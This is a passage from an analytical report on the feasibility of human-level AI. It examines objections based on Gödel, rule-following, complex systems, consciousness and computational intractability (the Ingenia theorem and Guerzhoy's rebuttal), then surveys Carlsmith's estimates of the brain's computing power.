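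Even if the argument succeeded, it would have limited consequences for human-level AI. Lucas claimed only that a mind is better than a given machine in one respect. The standard here is an average person, and most people can't follow Gödel's theorem, let alone apply it to a formal description of themselves. Programs have also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so whatever insight they lack has not prevented them from doing mathematics. Penrose can answer that everyday thought uses the same uncomputable understanding, but then he needs evidence beyond Gödel's theorem.

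The physics Penrose proposes doesn't supply it. He suggests that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that explaining it will take a revolution in physics. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for such effects to be easy to find. Klein also pointed out that Penrose accepts that neurons fire in a classical way.

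### Following rules and exceeding Turing machines

Hubert Dreyfus objected to AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) on the grounds that experts don't work by applying rules. A good driver, for example, sees that a gap is too small without consulting a rule. Rules also need to be interpreted, and if that required further rules, the process would never end. On this view, much of what people know is a practical familiarity with the world that nobody could write out as a list of facts.

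This was a serious objection to the AI of the time, which relied heavily on rules and facts written by programmers, but it doesn't show that the brain is uncomputable. A computer can calculate a planet's orbit even though the planet doesn't move by looking up rules. A neural network follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of those rules has to be about driving. Chalmers noted in 2010 that Dreyfus allowed that the brain could be a mechanical system that works by processes below the level of symbols, as neural networks do. Anyone using Dreyfus against the premise would have to show that these lower-level processes are uncomputable.

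Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, makes the stronger claim that human beings exceed Turing machines. In his commentary on Chalmers, he argued that AI is restricted to what Turing machines can do, so it can never reach the human level. He added that a system at the Turing level can never create one above it, so ordinary AI could not lead to far more intelligent machines either.

Chalmers gave four answers. First, there is little reason to think that people exceed Turing machines, because Chalmers thinks the Gödelian arguments Bringsjord made for this elsewhere fail. Second, intelligence is different from the class of functions a system can compute. If people are at the Turing level, then so are mice and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of that level. Third, a digital AI that could observe and manipulate an uncomputable process in nature might use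 it to build a machine above its own level. Fourth, if human brains exploit such a process, engineers might be able to as well. The fourth answer matters most to the argument about dates, because in it Chalmers grants Bringsjord's main claim.

### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith are materialists who object to the premise without appealing to anything beyond physics or Turing machines. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they restate their 2022 book's argument that AGI is impossible because nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system such as the brain.

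Landgrebe and Smith correctly call Deutsch's principle a conjecture. They argue that even if it is true, it only implies that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and the exact starting state. A quantum simulation would require specifying some 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can get the equations, parameters and measurements. They explicitly do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once known.

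Their more general argument concerns ergodic processes, in which the average over time for one case equals the average over many cases at one moment. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a player repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin toss that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the stake by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake becomes about $13,000 on average, but the median player has about 50 cents. A forecast based only on the average would badly mislead nearly every player.

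Landgrebe and Smith think that human behavior and its environment are non-ergodic in a far more complicated way. Machine learning uses past examples to predict future ones, and its usual guarantees assume that both come from the same fixed distribution. If the world keeps changing, even excellent results on old data don't guarantee good results on new data.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, had already answered the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot": scientists may have no method at present for modelling complex systems fully, or such a method may be logically impossible. A claim of logical impossibility needs a proof like Turing's proof about the halting problem. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith claim logical impossibility but support it only with the lack of present methods and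 the opinions of eminent physicists.

His other reply matters more because it holds even if nobody ever models a brain completely. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces a system's internal workings in detail, from simulation, which need only produce the same results. AGI doesn't require perfect emulation, just as a balloonist doesn't need to track every atom of gas in the balloon. There is no generic brain to emulate, only the brains of particular people, which vary, so an artificial system only has to fall somewhere within the human range. People also act on incomplete knowledge and make mistakes, so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety to drive as well as a person.

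The guarantees that Landgrebe and Smith find missing from machine learning are missing from human learning too. A child also learns from a limited past and must cope with a changing future. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains manage this, often without preparation, so they need a reason why no artificial system could do it even imperfectly. Their prediction that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material can be tested, but it concerns particular methods of learning, not whether a physical brain is computable. A theorem about computation could show that human cognition is too hard to learn in practice, but that is a separate question from whether it is computable.

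Landgrebe and Smith also say that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process. But each human being is only one such path. A machine that followed one person's path could do what that person does, even if it couldn't forecast anyone else's future.

### Copying one mind or making a typical one

A chaotic process can still be computable, though this is often misunderstood. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start soon become large, and parts of the brain may behave like this. A computer with a sufficiently accurate starting state can work out what happens next, but measuring that state accurately enough is extremely demanding.

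If small errors in a brain simulation doubled every hundredth of a second (an invented figure), an initial error of one part in a trillion would grow as large as the signal after about 40 doublings, or 0.4 seconds. Errors would double 6,000 times in a minute, so following the same brain for that long would require measurements accurate to about 1,800 decimal places, which no instrument will ever provide.

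This matters far more for predicting exactly what one person will say a minute from now than for building a machine with ordinary human abilities. *Computing over the Reals* gives a coin toss as an example of a process that is virtually impossible to simulate numerically, because it is so sensitive to its starting conditions. Yet a very simple program can imitate a fair coin by producing heads half the time. It won't match any particular series of tosses, but it can replace a coin when people need a fair way to choose between two options.

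Brains tolerate small disturbances. Their molecules jostle at random, and a cup of coffee changes the activity of many neurons, but a person who drinks one can still speak English. A simulation whose random errors were no larger than this natural noise would probably behave within the normal human range, although it would soon diverge from the brain it copied.

The harder problem is systematic error, where the mistakes all go in the same direction. The writer in The New Atlantis warned that approximations in a brain model might cancel out as noise or might add up to wild differences in behavior, and that nobody knew which. If a model made every synapse slightly too strong, running it longer wouldn't average out the mistake. So when someone cites chaos as an argument against brain simulation, it matters whether the errors are random or systematic, because systematic errors can ruin a model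 of a typical mind as well as a copy of a particular one.

### Understanding, consciousness and living tissue

Some of the best-known objections to AI don't deny that a machine could perform as well as a person. In the usual example, John Searle's Chinese room (1980), someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following instructions based on the shapes of the characters. The replies convince Chinese speakers outside. As *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) summarizes the point, passing such a test wouldn't mean that the person understood the language. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

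The thought experiment assumes that the room gives good answers. If Searle is right, a machine could draft a usable contract in Chinese without understanding a word of it. Searle didn't appeal to anything beyond physics, either. Rapaport quotes his remark that human bodies, including brains, are machines. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through biological powers that a program doesn't have merely by running.

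Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next reply. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain to be stored. The example may still succeed as an objection to judging intelligence by behavior. This report defines human-level AI by behavior, so Block's point limits what the conclusion means but doesn't make it less likely.

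In a more recent account, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on features of living bodies, such as metabolism and the constant work of staying alive. He thinks the brain makes predictions primarily to regulate the body, and that experience grows out of this regulation. A computer that only simulated the process might have no experience, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separable, so he can expect machines to become very capable without becoming conscious. Rapaport adds that a simulation of information processing can be the real thing, since a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers.

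Mazviita Chirimuuta's biological argument concerns what machines can do. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) asks what engineers could feasibly build in another material, rather than what is computable in principle. Brains signal with chemicals as well as electricity, and the chemicals work because of their shapes. Chirimuuta argues that evolution favored processes that exploit such properties because general-purpose computing wastes energy. If so, reproducing these processes in silicon would take drastically more resources, and human-like AGI would have to wait for a breakthrough in bioengineering or in new kinds of computing hardware.

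A brain uses far less power than a large computing cluster. Chirimuuta quotes figures of about 17 watts and about 2 megawatts, a ratio of nearly 120,000. But at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the cluster's electricity costs $200 an hour, which is expensive for one worker and easily affordable for a laboratory. Chirimuuta also sets a stricter target than human-level AI, because the machine has to match the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to think the computation is less likely to be practical, and it doesn't bear on whether the brain is computable.

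### Borrowing the brain's physics

Chalmers's last answer to Bringsjord is meant to work even if the brain does something uncomputable. Human beings are natural systems, so any uncomputable process behind their intelligence must exist in nature. He sees no obvious reason why an artificial system couldn't use it too. If Penrose is right about microtubules, for example, engineers might put microtubules, or something that works like them, into a machine.

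This is a strong argument that human-level machines are possible. Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* describes one way it might fail, which is that the universe could contain uncomputable processes that nobody could harness for extra computing power. But if ordinary human thought depends on such a process, brains already harness it in some way. Still, perhaps only tissue that grows can do so, in which case the "machine" might look more like a laboratory-grown brain than a computer.

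The reply is much less useful to somebody who expects human-level machines within decades. That forecast relies on digital computers becoming cheaper and more powerful, which wouldn't help if the brain depends on an uncomputable process. Engineers would first have to discover that process and learn to control it, and nobody can estimate from chip prices how long that would take. If the brain turned out to be a quantum computer, forecasters could look at progress in quantum hardware instead, but they have no comparable trend for undiscovered physics.

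The reply adds little to a forecast for a specific date, as the illustrative table of premises shows. The table gave computability a probability of 0.95 if the brain is physical, which leaves 0.05 for a physical brain that does something uncomputable. Suppose that in this case there is still a 10% chance that engineers will build a human-level machine from the brain's own physics by 2056. That adds 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about half a percentage point, to a total of 41%. Someone who asks only whether such machines are possible can add back nearly all of the 5%.

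## Whether human-level cognition is too hard to compute or learn

A computable task can still be impractical, like the table with 10³⁰ rows, and this could block human-level AI in two ways. Running a mind might take too many operations, or running one might be practical while finding the right program takes far too much computation. The second possibility is more serious, and in 2024 six researchers published what they described as a proof of it.

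### Fast methods and hard cases

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If a method takes *n*³ steps for *n* items, doubling the number of items multiplies the work by eight. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, going from 50 items to 100 multiplies the work by about 10¹⁵. Better hardware hardly helps with exponential growth. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, so if computing power doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to get from 50 items to 60.

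Suppose a host is choosing dinner guests under conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". Checking a proposed guest list against the conditions is quick, but finding a list that meets them all may not be. When one option in a condition fails, the host may have to try both of the others, and these choices multiply from one condition to the next. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

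SAT is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, was still unproved in June 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Respect the P v NP Problem*).

If each condition has only two options, however, the host's problem becomes easy. Suppose that Ann or Bob must come, that Carol must come if Ann does, and that Bob and Carol can't both come. Inviting Ann means inviting Carol and leaving out Bob, which settles the list. Ruling out one option always forces the other, so the choices don't multiply, and fast methods exist for any number of guests. Every problem of this kind is still a case of SAT. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so if P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every input,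 but a particular input may still be easy. According to the same blog post, AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the good things people would expect if P equalled NP.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI from data about people. She can draw as many accurate, unbiased examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that human thought is a computation, so a suitable program exists. That program may be quick to run, because their result concerns only the difficulty of finding it.

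They also set her a very low target. In each situation *s*, some set of behaviors *B*ₛ, out of all possible behaviors *B*, counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia's program *A* has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it, where *n* measures how complex the situations are. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*³, a program that succeeds 1.0001% of the time is good enough. Her method needs only a non-negligible chance of producing such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

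To show that it is intractable, they use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of *n* ones and zeros, each with a label that is also one or zero, and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program, no longer than a given length, predicts the label correctly every time.
2. No program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to decide whether the labels on a set of strings follow a rule or are random. A rule might label each string by whether it contains an odd number of ones, while random labels might come from coin tosses. The two cases are as different as possible, but a complicated rule can produce labels that look just like coin tosses. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, on standard assumptions.

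The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

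In the second case no program can beat a coin toss, so the answer will be right unless a program passes the test by luck. In the first case a good program exists, and enough repetitions will almost certainly find one. For example, if each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method, and they call this the Ingenia theorem.

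They conclude from it that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they describe existing systems as decoys. In their view, building one ability at a time wouldn't help, because engineers who could make all the pieces and assemble them quickly would have a fast way to make the whole. They recognize that this seems to conflict with how impressive AI systems have become, but answer that people who find an AI very human-like haven't tested it critically enough.

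That answer might explain why people overestimate how human an AI is, but a system only has to do slightly better than chance to meet the theorem's standard. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters, and hardly any of them are sensible replies to a greeting. A chatbot that gives a sensible reply even one time in ten does far better than chance. Yet Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet the standard. Critical tests can reveal many differences between chatbots and people, but those differences don't show that chatbots' replies are no better than random letters.

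Even a sound proof would leave another gap, because Dr. Ingenia's program has to behave as people do, whereas human-level AI only has to perform as well as they do. For example, a chess program can play excellently while making moves that no human player would consider.

### The same proof for pictures

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a more basic problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter *D* for two different things. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, *D* is the pattern of situations and behaviors found among humans, but in the proof it is any pattern that a reasonably fast program could generate examples of.

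The reduction fails if *D* means human behavior. Dr. Ingenia's method might work very well on records of what people do and be useless on arbitrary strings with arbitrary labels, so it wouldn't let anyone solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If *D* can be any pattern, the proof works, but it shows only that some patterns are easy to compute and infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. One of Guerzhoy's examples is cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way designed to be hard to reverse.

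Human behavior is far from arbitrary. Records of human chess games, for instance, follow the rules of chess, and natural images have a hierarchical structure. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has treated it as significant that the proof covers only patterns a fast program can generate. But this restriction still allows many patterns that no human would produce, such as streams of ungrammatical nonsense.

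The mistake is easier to see if "human-like behavior" is replaced with "correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But AlexNet learned to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy acknowledges the remote possibility that ImageNet is intractable and researchers solved it anyway, so he adds a task that is certainly tractable, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would show that this is intractable too.

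Guerzhoy compares the error to declaring one particular SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-hard. That problem might be an easy one, like the dinner with two options per condition. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behavior is one of the hard cases. They also haven't found a minimum for the real difficulty, although they say they have. Perfect data makes Dr. Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every possible pattern may make it much harder.

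*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, objects more broadly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities, because its results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem as its size grows without limit. This goes too far, and it doesn't quite fit the Ingenia theorem, which also covers methods that use chance and succeed only some of the time. The problem with applying the theorem is that nobody has connected it to human behavior.

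Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a repaired proof, but he describes three obstacles to one:

- A repaired proof needs a mathematical definition of human-like behavior, which nobody has.
- It might instead concentrate on some unlearnable part of human behavior. With pen and paper, for example, people can carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to predict. But if the data includes their written steps, learning may become much easier. If it leaves them out, the task may be unfair. No machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is used only once, and neither could a person without the key.
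- It would have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No method is best for every possible problem, but a method can suit a particular kind of data very well. AlexNet's design suited natural images, and some other design might suit human behavior.

Guerzhoy rebuts a supposed proof that human-level AI is impossible, but he does not claim that such AI is achievable. He grants that people may never discover the right inductive biases, and that nobody has shown that human behavior can be learned in a reasonable time.

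Whether the Ingenia theorem applies to human behavior makes a large difference to the illustrative table of premises. The theorem concerns the premise that somebody finds the software, but it covers only learning from examples of behavior, and a brain scan, for instance, is a different kind of information. If the theorem did apply, the software would have to come from copying a brain or repeating evolution. With invented probabilities of 0.1 for each, the software premise would drop from 0.6 to 0.19, and the product of all the premises from 41% to about 13%. Someone who accepts Guerzhoy's critique but still gives a 5% chance that human behavior is this hard to learn should lower the software premise only to about 0.58, and the product to 39%.

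### The claim in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026 in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They treat the theorem as established and conclude that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The theorem can't support that comparison, because it concerns how the number of computational steps grows as situations become more complex. To convert that growth into years, they would need to know how complex human situations are in the theorem's terms and how many steps the best method takes for situations that complex.

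In a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks" and deny only that they can do so across all domains. The preprint also makes the stronger claim that these systems can't possibly approximate human behavior in any reliable way. The published article narrows this to the claim that they can't realistically do so in any reliable, domain-general way.

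This doesn't answer the ImageNet example, even though sorting photographs is a narrow task, because the proof contains nothing about generality. Its "behaviors" are single ones and zeros, and its "situations" are strings with no meaning. Pointing out that ImageNet pictures are small doesn't help either, because a machine can learn the brightness test for pictures of any size. Van Rooij and Guest don't cite Guerzhoy in the preprint, although his critique had been public since November 2024. It has since appeared in Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that published the theorem.

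Van Rooij and Guest also rely on an earlier paper, *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021), which they cite as proof that generating theories of cognition is intractable. It models the task scientists face when they observe a system's behavior and infer what processes could plausibly produce it. If they are right, that is a reason to expect slow progress in explaining the mind, but engineers can train a system that works without being able to explain it.

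### Running a brain and finding one

The brain is good evidence that running human-level cognition is practical, because it does this in real time on about 20 watts. Arguments that thinking requires solving an intractable problem must therefore be wrong about what brains do, unless brains have some physical resource that computers lack.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an argument of this kind in 2000, holding that human cognition requires solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what an action changes without checking everything it leaves alone. This problem is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. People take shortcuts and sometimes forget that moving the table also moves the coffee on it. A machine can make such mistakes too and still be at the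 level of an average person.

The brain shows only that cognition is practical in living tissue. This doesn't resolve Chirimuuta's doubts about silicon or exclude the possibility that the brain relies on large-scale quantum computation. If neither objection is decisive, the question is how many operations human-level cognition takes.

The brain is much weaker evidence about how hard such a system is to find. Someone who knows the combination to a 15-digit lock can open it in seconds, but trying every combination at one per second would take over 30 million years. Seeing the lock open doesn't show how long the combination took to find, and a working brain likewise doesn't show how much searching evolution and upbringing did to produce it.

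Guerzhoy nevertheless thinks the existence of people is a problem for anyone who believes that such systems are intractable to produce. If human beings are physical, a physical process on Earth produced them. He argues that either P = NP, so that seemingly intractable problems have fast solutions, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. The second option is less absurd than it sounds, because only planets where the event happened have observers. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP.

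His own earlier critique suggests a less drastic possibility. Producing a mind may be intractable in the worst case but manageable in the case that evolution faced, just as some dinners are easy to arrange. Evolution also only had to produce brains of a certain size, not solve a problem that grows without limit. People could then exist even if P ≠ NP, without an exponentially unlikely event. Evolution's search could still have been too long for any laboratory to repeat.

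Children are closer to Dr. Ingenia's situation than evolution is. They learn to behave like the people around them, partly by watching a limited and imperfect sample of what those people do. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, and a newborn's brain would count as one. If no practical method could learn human behavior from examples, children would have to get nearly all of it from their genes or from being corrected, and it is hard to believe that they learn a language such as Finnish that way. But engineers have to find their own starting point, whereas a child's brain already has inductive biases that suit the task.

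## How much computing power would match the brain

Forecasters need an estimate of the brain's computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) to work out when computers could match it. Neurons don't perform these operations, so any such figure is an estimate of how many would be equivalent to what neurons do. Published estimates range from 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Many later writers take their figure from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate.

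### Enough, minimum or equivalent

Carlsmith uses a comparison to explain what he is estimating. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and has only an old bridge nearby to judge how many bricks to buy. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the minimum could be much lower because the old builders may have used more than they needed. If the old bridge is made of steel, nobody can say how many bricks are "equivalent" to it without first specifying what the bricks have to do.

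The brain's "equivalent" in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) might mean the computing power needed to do the same tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, or to run a system that engineers could realistically discover. These amounts could differ by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith estimates an amount that would be enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software.

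The hardware premise needs an amount of computing power that is enough to match the brain. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough and laboratories have it, then processing speed isn't what stops them from running a human-level machine. Machines may reach the human level with less, and studying the brain doesn't reveal the minimum. For example, multiplying two five-digit numbers in one's head takes a vast number of spikes, but a chip does it in one operation.

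Carlsmith's standard is also higher than average human performance. His example tasks include getting a perfect score, within six hours, on new problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to imitate the brain's parts. A cell affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends, so a model can leave out anything inside the cell that doesn't change those signals. The main calculation is

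FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, and that imitating the effect of one spike takes between 1 and 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but their average rate is probably much lower because each spike uses energy. One calculation from 2003, which Carlsmith cites, found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Some older estimates treated rates above 100 as typical. In 1999 the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. With one spike per second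 instead of 200, the same calculation gives 10¹⁴.

One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real synapse, the effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, which one engineer estimates takes 40 FLOP to model. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP includes this and a margin for other complications.

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of roughly 10¹¹ neurons, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A million FLOP/s per neuron is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane. The model takes about 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to find that much detail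 unnecessary. He allows a similar range for learning and rounds the total to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other ways of signalling would add much to the computing power needed. Some neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, but these spread slowly, affect whole groups of cells, and may take several hundred spikes to release. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, respond to signals and can influence neurons, but there are only about as many glia as neurons, and they use far less energy. He is less sure about electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but a model might have to update them constantly.

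The choice of which events to count matters more than any of these. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but many simulations update every synapse at every time step. Even in the simplest model, with a thousand steps per second and one FLOP per step, the same synapses then need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Two estimates based on the same view of the brain can therefore differ because they count different events.

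The method can also produce a figure that is far too high. Suppose somebody who didn't understand computers applied it to Nvidia's V100 graphics chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses might overstate the brain's useful computation in the same way, since large groups of neurons often seem to represent only a few quantities. Neuroscientists can't settle this yet because they don't know what most of the brain's circuits are computing.

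### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts instead with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million ganglion cells carry its output to the rest of the brain. Moravec assumed that each cell signals ten times a second whether its patch of the image contains an edge or a movement. In his experience with robots, a computer needed about 100 calculations to detect either. Matching the retina would therefore take 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, calculations per second.

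Scaling the retina estimate up to the whole brain requires a ratio between the two. The brain has at least a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses. The ratios of mass and volume fall in between. Moravec used 100,000, which gave him 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Later researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that ganglion cells produce in response to natural images. Carlsmith calculated how much computing power two of these networks would need to cover a whole retina, and the results are far higher than Moravec's estimate.

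| Basis of the estimate | Retina (operations per second) | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Network trained on salamander cells | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Network trained on primate cells | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

Moravec's figure is probably too low for the retina, which also adapts to changes in light and anticipates where a moving object will be. But the network figures may be much too high. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, most of it in a first layer that all the cells share. A typical experiment covers about ten cells, so this is 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina instead assumes that 2,500 cells could share the network, which works out to about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. That assumption, which is unrelated to biology, lowers the result two-hundredfold.

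Another reason to suspect that these networks are wasteful is that predicting a cell's exact spikes can take much more computation than performing the cell's function. The salamander network processes black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. With half as many operations, an efficient image classifier can sort ten larger colour images a second into a thousand categories, a task that must include some of the edge detection the retina does.

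Carlsmith also tried using such a classifier to stand in for part of the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The classifier needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. In his middle case, he assumes that matching human vision would take 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that people use between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity to classify images. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give him results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls the inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the fraction is well defined.

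### Limits from energy and communication

Physics might supply a ceiling. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

A brain using 20 watts spends 20 joules a second, which could pay for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

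Converting erasures into FLOP requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least eight bits. An ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore do at most about 10²¹ such operations a second. Standard circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ a second.

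Matching the brain could take more computing power than this ceiling, because the principle limits only how many bits the brain erases, and the brain may do something useful that erases few bits but takes many FLOP to imitate. In theory, a computer can carry out any calculation with hardly any erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that matching the brain would take much less than the ceiling, but others weren't.

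The ceiling is probably far above what the brain actually does. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study which found that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing the ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ bits per second by those factors leaves roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. This overlaps with the range from counting spikes, but only weakly supports it because bits aren't FLOP.

The fourth method is based on communication within the brain. A computer's processors sit idle if its parts can't exchange results quickly enough, so the speed at which signals move around the brain may give a clue to how much computing it does. Carlsmith reports two attempts in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). AI Impacts, a research group, counted spikes crossing synapses as steps along a network and estimated between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Supercomputers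 perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step they can make, which suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, compared the brain's communication with that of a V100 GPU and judged the brain's to be no better, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two estimates differ by at least a factor of 100, depending on whether supercomputers or the V100 are taken to have a normal balance between communication and computing.

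### Carlsmith's conclusion and the higher estimates

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These are his personal judgments, not averages of the four methods. He also warned that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures.

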